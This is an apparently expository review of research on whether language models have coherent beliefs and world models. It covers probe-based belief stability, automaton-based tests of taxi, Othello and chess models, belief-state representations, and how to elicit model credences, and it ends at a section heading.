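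Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They report that large models do well on accuracy, and that steering them along the directions found by the probes reliably changes their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. The weakest result was for coherence, the criterion that matters most for judging consistency, which was only "moderate".

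### How well a belief survives alongside others

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs should also be stable as new information arrives. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) propose a measure of something close to this. They imagine a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

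Their measure adapts an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who requires a belief to remain probable given anything the believer doesn't reject. Let $X$ be the set of statements that a model either believes or has no opinion on, and let $t$ be the lowest probability at which it counts as believing something. The graded stability of a belief $P$ is the share of the other statements in $X$ that leave the probability of $P$ above $t$:

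$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ in } X \text{, other than } P \text{, with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements in } X \text{ other than } P}.$$

Suppose that $t$ is 0.5, and that $X$ contains the belief that Oslo is in Norway and the four statements below. (Norminsk and Jamoates are invented names from the study's data.)

| Statement supposed | Probability that Oslo is in Norway |
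|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.90 |
| Surat is in India | 0.88 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.70 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.10 |

The probability stays above 0.5 in three of the four cases, so the stability is 0.75. By Leitgeb's standard, the belief would simply be unstable.

Dies and colleagues measured this in 12 models from four families, all released between February 2024 and March 2025. Their statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. One probe classified single statements as true, false or neither, with "neither" used for statements about invented things. A second probe did the same for sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$", and they used its probability of "true" as their estimate of $\Pr(P \mid x)$. The threshold $t$ was the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the first probe classified as true, and ranged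 from 0.36 to 0.56.

Across the 12 models, the median of each model's average belief stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. The probability of a statement on its own explained less than half of the variation in stability. Different models also tended to have the same unusually fragile beliefs, even after Dies and colleagues accounted for those probabilities. They acknowledge that this could be due to the statements or the method, since they used the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model.

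Conflicts like the one about Oslo can't explain these results. For each model, $X$ contained about 1,200 statements about cities, so a single contradiction would lower a belief's stability by less than 0.001. A stability of 0.88 means that about 145 of the statements lowered the estimate to or below the threshold. The data contains only about four statements per city, so nearly all of the 145 must be about other places. Supposing that Surat is in India should not change the estimate for whether Oslo is in Norway.

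A model might still be sensitive to irrelevant statements, which would be a real fault. But the measure can also fall for another reason, which has to do with how Dies and colleagues labelled the sentences for their second probe. They used the following rule:

| $x$ | $P$ | "Given $x$, $P$" |
|---|---|---|
| True or neither | True | True |
| True or neither | False | False |
| True or neither | Neither | Neither |
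| False | Anything | Neither |

Since the sentence isn't true when $x$ is false, any doubt about $x$ lowers the estimate. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "Oslo is in Norway" and a probability of 0.45 that $x$, an unrelated statement, is false. If it treats the two as independent, the probability that Oslo is in Norway and $x$ isn't false is $0.9 \times 0.55 = 0.495$. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the belief about Oslo counts as unstable, although its ordinary conditional probability is still 0.9.

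Dies and colleagues say their estimate differs from an ordinary conditional probability. They chose it so that a shift from "true" to "neither" would count against a belief. They also tried a second estimate that leaves out cases where the conditional is neither true nor false. Stability was then generally close to 1, but the rankings from the two methods still agreed to some extent in every case. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the scores, as Dies and colleagues also conclude.

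### Stability when a user objects

Dies and colleagues tested whether stability matters for behaviour by pairing beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the models whether each statement was true or false, then objected three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" They recorded the probability of the model's original answer after each objection and averaged the size of the changes. If the probability went from 0.95 to 0.90, then to 0.70, then back up to 0.80, the average change would be about 0.12.

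The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models in each domain. The effects were small, with median differences of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. In 24 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero, and in one other the less stable beliefs clearly moved less. The measure also counts increases in confidence, so it doesn't directly measure how often a model gives up a belief.

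This is some evidence that the probes detect something that affects behaviour, which matters because the probes' results depend so much on method. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to identify beliefs from a model's internals are too fragile on their own. But the objections contained no new information about the statements, while the stability measure concerns how well a belief holds up when the model supposes something else. A closer test would state $x$ in the conversation and check whether the model's answer about $P$ changes as the probe predicts.

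It's also unclear how stable a belief should be. Dies and colleagues note that a false belief held against all counterevidence would be very stable but completely unreliable.

### How much of the coherence belongs to the probe?

Dies and colleagues also tested whether their probabilities were coherent. Each pair of statements has nine probabilities, because $P$, $x$ and "Given $x$, $P$" can each be true, false or neither. These are coherent if a single set of probabilities for the combined states of $P$ and $x$ could produce all nine under the labelling rule. For example, "Given $x$, $P$" can't be more likely to be true than $P$ is, and its probability of being neither must be at least the probability that $x$ is false.

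In every model and domain, at most 0.21 per cent of pairs were exactly coherent, but most were fairly close. Dies and colleagues measured each pair's distance from coherence as the root mean square of the nine changes needed to reach the nearest coherent set of probabilities. The median distance across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words.

They describe these adjustments as modest, but it is unclear how much the models contribute to this result. The rule that defines coherence here also supplied the labels for training the second probe. If both probes learned their labels perfectly and were always certain, their outputs would be exactly coherent because the labels are. The model would need to provide enough information to tell true statements from false ones, but it wouldn't need coherent credences of its own.

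The choice of pairs makes the test even easier. Dies and colleagues included only pairs in which the first probe had classified $P$ as true and $x$ as true or neither. Whenever those classifications are correct, the rule labels "Given $x$, $P$" as true. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model handles false suppositions coherently.

A probe that ignored $x$ could also come close to coherence. Suppose the probabilities of true, false and neither are 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06 for $P$, and 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07 for $x$. If the second probe repeats the numbers for $P$, the only problem is that the conditional has a probability of 0.06 of being neither, while $x$ has a probability of 0.08 of being false. Moving 0.02 from false to true in the numbers for $x$ fixes this, so the distance from coherence is less than 0.01, which is smaller than the median for cities.

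This calculation shows that a small distance is weak evidence about the model unless it is clearly smaller than the distance such a simple probe would produce on the same statements. It doesn't show that the actual probe ignored $x$.

A second type of probe broadly reproduced the main findings, but a third, which classifies activations by comparing them with the average for each label, gave less coherent results. Dies and colleagues explain that this third type isn't designed to produce well-calibrated probabilities. That seems reasonable, but it means the same models look more or less coherent depending on which probe researchers use.

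To separate the model's contribution from the probe's, researchers could apply the first probe, which learned only from single statements, to sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$". If its outputs were still nearly coherent, the labels for conditionals could not be responsible. Researchers could also retrain the second probe with labels from a different rule, such as Bruno de Finetti's, under which the conditional is neither true nor false whenever $x$ is neither true nor false. If the results fitted whichever rule supplied the labels, the coherence would probably come from the probe's training.

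## Whether a model has one coherent map of its world

Some faults in a model's picture of a domain appear only over many steps. For example, a street map might look right at every junction but allow different routes from the same corner depending on how the driver arrived. Researchers look for such faults in domains whose rules they know completely, such as board games and street networks. A model that predicts well in one of these domains may have a single world model, or many local rules that each work in familiar situations.

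### Same state, same continuations

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider deterministic finite automata, which are domains with a finite number of states where each action in a state either leads to exactly one next state or breaks the rules. For a taxi in a city, the state includes its current intersection. Going north from there either leads to one particular intersection or is impossible because no street goes that way.

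Where the taxi can go next depends only on the intersection it has reached, not on how it got there. Two histories that lead to the same state must therefore allow exactly the same continuations. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation must be legal after one history but not the other, since otherwise the two states would be the same. These principles come from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages.

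In this framework, a model recovers the domain if, after every legal history, it accepts exactly the legal continuations. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model does this if and only if it always gets the set of legal next moves exactly right. But a model that is nearly always right about the next move can still be far from recovering the domain.

### A model that knows nothing about the board

Their counterexample is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and $n$ rows. Two players take turns dropping discs into columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A model could ignore the game and always give each column a probability of 1/7.

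Each column can hold from 0 to $n$ discs, and all but one of these $n+1$ possibilities leave room for another. The share of states in which no column is full is therefore

$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7.$$

Every move the model might choose is legal in about 34 per cent of states on the usual six-row board, but in 99.3 per cent of states on a board with a thousand rows, even though the model has no information about where the discs are.

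Checking several moves ahead exposes the problem. Suppose two boards are identical except that column 1 has room for three more discs on board A and only two on board B, with room in every other column. Any single move is legal on both boards, but playing column 1 three times is legal only on A. *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes systems that predict one step from systems that can simulate many.

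### The Myhill–Nerode boundary

The Myhill–Nerode boundary between two states, $q_1$ and $q_2$, is the set of continuations that are legal from $q_1$ and become illegal from $q_2$ only at the last move. For boards A and B, the sequence 1, 1, 1 is on the boundary, and so is 2, 1, 1, 1. The sequence 1, 1, 1, 2 is not, because its third move already distinguishes the boards.

A model has a boundary too. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in the continuation a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. For one history that leads to $q_1$ and another that leads to $q_2$, the model's boundary is the set of shortest continuations that it accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.

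Write $B$ for the true boundary and $B_m$ for the model's. Let $D$ be all the continuations, of any length, that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and let $D_m$ be all those that the model accepts after the first history but not after the second. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The Connect-4 model accepts every continuation after every history, so its recall is 0 for every pair of boards.

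Distinction precision and distinction recall are the averages of these figures over pairs of different states. Compression precision uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary between two such histories is empty, so any difference in the continuations the model accepts after them is an error. The pair scores 1 if there is no difference and 0 if there is one. Since nobody can check every continuation, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 from the model after one history and test them after the other. If the model rejects any of them, the pair scores 0.

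This test is strict. If each of the 30 continuations had a 2.3 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, about half of pairs would fail, because $0.977^{30} \approx 0.5$. A model could therefore have a compression precision of 0.5 even if it treats the two histories alike nearly all the time.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from the shortest routes, and another from the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic. The third learned from random walks, which wander before reaching the destination.

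On new pairs of origin and destination, the models produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The first model found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases. Probes could also read the taxi's current intersection from the activations. The new tests gave a very different impression:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
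|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished states almost perfectly, but half of its pairs failed the compression test. When the test covered only one move ahead, the model's compression precision was 1.00, so the fault appeared only in longer continuations.

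The low recall of the other two models is partly a product of their training. A model that has seen only efficient routes has little reason to give a legal but pointless turn a probability above 0.01, and the test then counts that turn as rejected. This doesn't explain why the same models made illegal turns when a detour took them off an efficient route. In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving it a way to reach the destination. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

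| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The random-walk model was much more robust, though its score at 75 per cent fell to 0.51 when the detours were the legal turns that it assigned the lowest probability.

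Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 pairs of intersections and asked the model for a route between each pair. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. It chose the false street that made as much as possible of the remaining route valid. Even for the random-walk model, the resulting map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others.

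To test whether occasional errors could explain the map reconstructed from the model's routes, the researchers took correct routes and changed some labels at random, so that as many routes contained errors as in the model's output. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so they concluded that the model's own map was incoherent.

### Othello and seating puzzles

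Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on synthetic games had a compression precision of 0.98 and near-perfect distinction scores. The version trained on championship games had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, although the two had looked alike in earlier tests of legal moves and board probes. When random legal moves replaced 10 per cent of each model's choices, 97 per cent of the synthetic-game model's games remained valid, compared with 5 per cent of the championship model's. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain much less information about the rules.

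The test for language models used a puzzle about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. "Ann is in seat 1" followed by "Ben is in seat 2" leads to the same state as "Cal is in seat 3" followed by "Ann is in seat 1", so a model should accept the same further statements after both.

When the statements determined who sat in every seat, GPT-4 solved all the puzzles, and the other seven models solved 77 to 98 per cent. But GPT-4's compression precision was only 0.21, and no model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57. Vafa and colleagues write that no model's compression precision exceeded 0.40, but their table, which is the better guide because it lists each model's score, gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.

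GPT-4's score of about 21 per cent on the compression test could come from frequent mistakes on individual statements rather than two conflicting pictures of the seats. The test tried five further statements on each pair of histories, and a model failed if its judgments for the two histories differed on any of them. If a model judged each statement correctly 84 per cent of the time, with independent errors, its two judgments would agree on a given statement about 73 per cent of the time. They would agree on all five in only about 21 per cent of cases. The models tested are also from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

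### Inside the taxi model

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and concluded that the model has an accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position on it.

For each intersection, the researchers averaged the model's activations when the taxi was there. By finding the average closest to a new activation, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. They then tested whether the model uses this information. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they edited the activation to represent another intersection that was also one move away but required a different turn. In 200 such cases, the model chose the correct turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time. It did so only 8 per cent of the time when the edit used random intersections,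 and never without the edit.

A map must also show which intersections the streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues trained probes to predict which intersection each turn would lead to, and the probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time at intersections left out of their training. Some of this accuracy might come from geography, because the activations also encode latitude and longitude. In a second test, the model itself had to compute the next intersection. The researchers inserted the representation of an intersection, supplied a turn, and ranked intersections by how much their representations grew. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

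The model fits the representations of more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, so they overlap. On unfamiliar routes, the signal for the current intersection can become weaker than the signal for a wrong one. Many of these errors are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations. But when the wrong intersection allows different turns from the current one, the model may send the taxi down a street that doesn't exist.

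Such failures were most common when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 per cent of positions on ordinary routes met both conditions. In rides like those used to reconstruct the map, such positions made up 5.4 per cent of the total but accounted for 57.4 per cent of the rides that left the street network.

This suggests another explanation for the strange map. A randomly changed label leaves the rest of a route correct, so the algorithm can repair the error with a short street to the real next intersection. If the model tracks its position incorrectly, the rest of its route continues from the wrong place, and the algorithm may have to draw a longer street to get there. The comparison with random errors therefore shows that the model's errors are systematic, but they could be about position rather than streets.

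The compression results support the same conclusion. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories that led to the same intersection, 94 of which failed the compression test. In all 146 pairs, the activations after both histories encoded the correct intersection. The failures arose later, on long and unfamiliar continuations.

Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised compression precision from 0.524 to 0.691 and success with detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. In long rides like those used to reconstruct the map, the share without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The edit thus removed about two thirds of the failures in those rides, but only about a third of the compression failures and a quarter of the detour failures. A better edit might remove more.

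The models trained on shortest routes have quite different internal representations. Only 12.7 per cent of intersections in one model and 17.1 per cent in the other met the 90 per cent standard for reading the taxi's position. The earlier probe's 91 and 92 per cent were averages over positions on ordinary routes, which is an easier standard. Beckmann and colleagues also found little trace of the streets in these models. Both models did represent the direction of the destination, and steering that representation changed which way the taxi went. Representing direction and following rules for common routes may be enough to find shortest paths, and would explain why a single detour reduced the models' performance so much.

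Other training methods can help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, this method raised the accuracy of the street probes from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent, but raised compression precision only from 0.523 to 0.556. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once improves compression on the shortest-route data, though its detour test changed only 1 per cent of turns.

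### What carries over to a new task

Someone who understands a domain can learn something new about it from a few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this. They gave each state of a domain a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on 100 labelled histories. If the model represents the state, it should then give the same label to histories that lead to the same state, and be able to give different labels to histories that lead to different states. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

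A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves improved neither score. The trained models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When one of these models was trained to reconstruct the board and got it wrong, its board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

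Grouping states by their legal moves doesn't show that a model has only local rules and no map. A model that tracked only the legal moves would behave this way, but the random-walk taxi model also groups intersections by their legal turns, and it distinguishes nearly all of them. The grouping may only show that a little further training picks up the most prominent pattern in the activations.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on ten million simulated planetary systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the strength of gravity, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of planetary systems, one of which was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is a mass. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received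 the true masses, positions and velocities.

The model evidently doesn't apply Newton's law to the new task. But Kepler predicted orbits well without a law of force, so a system could have a coherent picture of how the planets move that isn't Newton's. The five different formulas are evidence against the model using some other single law of gravity, though fitting formulas to poor predictions could also produce different formulas.

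### Searching for an illegal move

Random tests can miss rare failures, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built opponents that try to cause them. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample disproves soundness. Soundness is a weaker requirement than Vafa and colleagues' recovery, because a sound model can leave out many legal moves. It also needs no probability threshold. This makes it suitable for models trained on good play, which may give a legal but terrible move almost no probability.

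Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models on different kinds of games. The ones with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time on test games. At a rate of 99.9 per cent, a model would still make an illegal move in about 7 per cent of games in which it made 75 moves, so some failures were to be expected. The strongest opponent they tested always played legally, but chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against a model trained on ten million random games to predict the next token.

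None of the 24 models was sound. One trained on 16 million human games seemed safer, failing in about 39 per cent of games that began with openings from its training data. But it failed in 67 per cent of games after 20 random legal moves and in 86 per cent after 60, so testing it on familiar positions had hidden much of the problem.

The study also found little connection between the board states that probes extracted and the moves the models chose. When one kind of opponent forced the models with the most training data into an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the extracted board at least 80 per cent of the time. So the information needed to reject it was usually present. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted board states had no causal role in most of the models. But their probes read only the last layer, whereas the successful edits to the taxi model were at layer 11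 of 48. A chess model could use its representation of the board in earlier layers and still go wrong in later ones.

### States that a model has to infer

In chess and street navigation, the history determines the state exactly. In other domains it only makes some states more likely than others. Suppose someone draws letters from one of two bags, chosen with equal probability. Bag A gives F 90 per cent of the time and bag B gives F 20 per cent of the time. After a single F, the probability that it is bag A is

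$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82.$$

In a hidden Markov model, the bag can also change between draws, with fixed probabilities. The best possible predictor tracks how probable each hidden state is. This set of probabilities is called a belief state, although it needn't be a belief in any richer sense. A predictor should make the same predictions after any two histories that lead to the same belief state, just as it should after two routes to the same intersection.

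Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available language models long strings of letters from 40 of these processes. The models had no special training for the task and had to work out the pattern from the prompt. Simple probes recovered the belief states from the models' activations, accounting for 83 to 99 per cent of the variation at the best layer. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief state in the activations with another, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new state. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect.

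A model could predict such a string quite well with a local rule based on the last few letters. On the study's four main example processes, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted about as accurately as a rule that used the last 4 to 11 letters. But for most of the processes, the activations contained more information about the belief state than a rule based on only the last letter could explain.

The activations might also represent only the probabilities of the next letter. In some processes these probabilities determine the belief state, so a probe can't show which of the two the activations represent. In others, two different belief states can give the same probabilities for the next letter but different ones for later letters, like the two Connect-4 boards. In those processes the activations usually did contain more than the next-letter probabilities, but Balcells and colleagues haven't established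 that the models use this information to predict anything beyond the next letter. They also selected processes that the models could predict well. These had only a few hidden states, so the results are encouraging but don't show that a language model could represent a whole city coherently.

### A map or many local rules

In the Manhattan tests, the random-walk model seems to have a map but lose track of its position on it, while the models trained on shortest routes seem to rely much more on local rules. Both kinds of model chose legal turns nearly 100 per cent of the time in ordinary tests.

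An evaluator could separate the possibilities by checking whether an error recurs across routes. Suppose a model sends the taxi north from an intersection with no street to the north. The evaluator can bring the taxi to the same intersection by twenty other routes, keeping the destination the same. If the map is faulty, the model should make the same mistake nearly every time. If the model relies on local rules or has lost its place, the mistake should depend on the route. To help tell these last two explanations apart, the evaluator can strengthen the signal for the correct intersection, which should prevent the mistake only if the model has usable information about that intersection.

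Editing the representation of one street, such as a bridge, would be even more informative. If every route depends on a single map, removing the bridge should change all the routes that would have crossed it, including those that begin far away. If the model has separate rules for separate routes, the edit would change only some of them. Beckmann and colleagues checked only the next turn after their position edit, so their result shows that the model uses its representation of an intersection, but not that a whole route depends on one map.

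### When nobody knows the true states

Vafa and colleagues' method requires the true automaton, both to find histories that lead to the same state and to decide which continuations are legal. They acknowledge this as its main limitation. Balogh and Jelasity's approach also works when there are infinitely many states, but it still needs a complete set of rules. The test with new tasks requires the evaluator to propose a world model first, and the result depends on which states the evaluator chooses to distinguish.

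Medicine and politics have no such rules, but an evaluator can still test part of the idea by finding two sequences of inputs that clearly describe the same situation. For example, they could give a model the same patient's symptoms in two different orders, ask the same series of follow-up questions after each, and repeat the procedure to allow for chance. If the answers reliably differ, the model's picture of the patient depends on the order of the symptoms. The evaluator must know that the order makes no medical difference, but doesn't need to know the right diagnosis.

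## Whether one set of beliefs lies behind a model's different answers

Two conflicting answers from a language model are inconsistent only if they come from the same believer. Two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has diabetes aren't inconsistent, as a single doctor would be if she believed both that the patient has it and that he doesn't. For a language model, it isn't obvious what the believer would be. It could be the trained network, the network as it runs in one conversation, or a character that the network plays.

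### The network, the conversation and the character

A language model learns from texts that disagree. It can predict better how an astronomy textbook and a flat-earther's blog each continue if it represents what each writer thinks. Representing both views is consistent, because "the blogger thinks the earth is flat" and "the earth is round" can both be true. The model would be inconsistent only if it represented the earth as both flat and round without attributing either view to anyone.

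*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates for what holds an AI system's beliefs. The network is a poor candidate because it behaves so differently across conversations that no coherent set of beliefs predicts all of its behaviour. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because one conversation can move between computers and one computer can handle many conversations.

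A single conversation is a more promising place to look for one set of beliefs, because it has its own internal state. As the model processes each token, its attention layers store results that later tokens can retrieve. Beckmann and Butlin describe a case in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it steered the line towards that word. If a chat service switches to a different network halfway through a conversation, the new network has to compute its own internal state from the transcript. A contradiction between the two halves may therefore reflect two separate sets of beliefs.

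The model can also change character within a conversation. Some long conversations push it from its usual helpful assistant character into one that claims to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin edited only the stored activations from the model's own earlier turns in one such conversation. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was before the edit, and a "language model" every time after it. They therefore add two candidates, a character within one conversation and a character across all the conversations in which it appears.

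The choice of what counts as the believer can change whether its beliefs are judged coherent. Suppose one user gives the assistant a timetable in which the last train leaves at ten, and another gives it a newer one in which the last train leaves at eleven. If each conversation is a separate believer, both are consistent, but if the assistant is one believer across all its conversations, it contradicts itself about the train, and with millions of users it would have a huge number of contradictory beliefs. An evaluator who treats the assistant as one believer should therefore test only what it brings to every conversation.

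It is unclear whether a character that a model plays has beliefs of its own. Beckmann and Butlin report one study in which the direction that marks claims as true or false depended on the character the model was playing. In another, a model's representations of truth changed little when it played historical figures, but changed more after training that made it broadly malicious. A model that answers as Charles Darwin is therefore probably like a novelist writing a character, and Darwin's mistakes shouldn't count against the coherence of the model's own beliefs. But a deeper change of character may change those beliefs.

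### Noticing an inconsistency in a story

Someone who notices that a story contradicts itself represents an inconsistency, but her own beliefs can still be consistent. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice such contradictions, using 25 pairs of short stories. In one story, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and then orders a cheeseburger. In the coherent version, which is otherwise nearly identical, she has never worried about her diet.

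Across six open models, probes could tell the two versions apart 80 to 96 per cent of the time at the end of the sentence about the cheeseburger, or its equivalent in the other stories, but only 60 to 82 per cent of the time by the end of the story. The models' own ratings distinguished the versions much less well. On a seven-point scale of coherence, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Only two of the six models separated them by more than a point.

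Such a model would be inconsistent if it believed both that the story is incoherent and that it is coherent, but whether it does depends on what the probes detect. De Langis and colleagues suspected that the probes might be detecting only surprise, so they added a third version, in which Mary's friend Joan has overheard people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant Mary. The cheeseburger now makes sense, although much of the text still suggests that Mary wouldn't order one. Probes could tell this version from the incoherent one only 41 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. If the activations mostly represent surprise, there is no contradiction, because a coherent story can be surprising.

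However, surprise doesn't fully explain the results either. A probe that detected surprise should easily distinguish the third version from the coherent one, in which the cheeseburger is what a reader would expect. The probes distinguished them only 43 to 54 per cent of the time. Perhaps the third version falls between the other two, and 25 stories of each kind are too few to separate it from either. The study shows that the activations contain information missing from the ratings, but not that the models hold two conflicting beliefs.

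The model may also still have the information even though accuracy drops by the end of the story, since later tokens can retrieve it from earlier ones. If we attribute beliefs to a whole conversation, a probe at one position may miss some of them.

### Which models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues think that norms of coherence apply only to some language models. Their premise is that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas a false daydream isn't. In a network trained only to predict text, the function of the internal states is to help predict text. A false picture of the world that improved the predictions would serve that function, so being false would not make it defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a network has no beliefs, even if it has a world model. There is also no reason to require the network to be consistent, because the text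 it models is inconsistent.

Further training can change this. If people reward the model for true answers, the states that produce those answers acquire the function of being true. Connecting the model to a camera, or training it on text that someone chose for being true, could have the same effect. Truths cannot contradict each other, so a state that is supposed to be true fails if it contributes to a contradiction. Similarly, the probability axioms apply because incoherent credences, like Nora's about the rain, are less accurate than they need to be.

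The argument is weakest in its claim that rewards give internal states the function of being true. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, people reward what they believe to be true. When they are mistaken, a state that tracked their opinions would be rewarded more than one that tracked the truth. Different people's opinions also conflict, so it isn't obvious that a model trained to match them ought to be consistent. The argument works best for subjects such as arithmetic, where the people giving rewards can check the answers.

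Even there, it supports demanding coherence only of the assistant character, or of conversations in which the model plays it, and not of the whole network. People reward the assistant for answering truthfully, but if a user asks the same network for a speech by a lying politician, truth isn't the goal.

It is also hard to test whether a model meets the demand. A model that contradicts itself could be failing to be rational, or it could be accurately reflecting inconsistent training text. To tell which, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models on text whose degree of inconsistency is known. They report that in early work of this kind, the models' probabilities seemed to reflect how inconsistent the training data was.

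### Credence from the next word

To apply the probability axioms to a model, Hofweber and colleagues need to know its credences. For a claim $p$, they propose asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and adding up the probabilities of all the answers that agree, written $as(p)$, and of all those that disagree, written $ds(p)$. The model's credence is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents and 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, its credence is 0.75. Credences defined this way can be incoherent, because the credences in $p$ and "not $p$" don't have to add up to 1.

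Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject a formula of this kind because it ignores answers such as "probably" and "unsure". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.08 to "yes", 0.02 to "no" and 0.9 to "unsure". The formula gives a credence of 0.8, the same as for a model that gives 0.8 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out such answers so they can check whether a model's expressions of doubt match its credences. Leaving out a remark like "I am quite sure" is sensible, but leaving out "unsure" in this example discards the evidence from an answer with nine tenths of the probability.

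Their other objection is more serious, because it would remain even if someone found a way to count "unsure". Rewording a question can change a model's probabilities, so it seems arbitrary to take the model's credence from one wording, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?"

Repeating a question and counting the answers has a similar problem. The counts depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would change the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.1. Keeling and Street suggest using the value developers used in training, which is typically 1, but they still see no clear reason why the counts should match the model's credences.

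### One number behind sixteen answers

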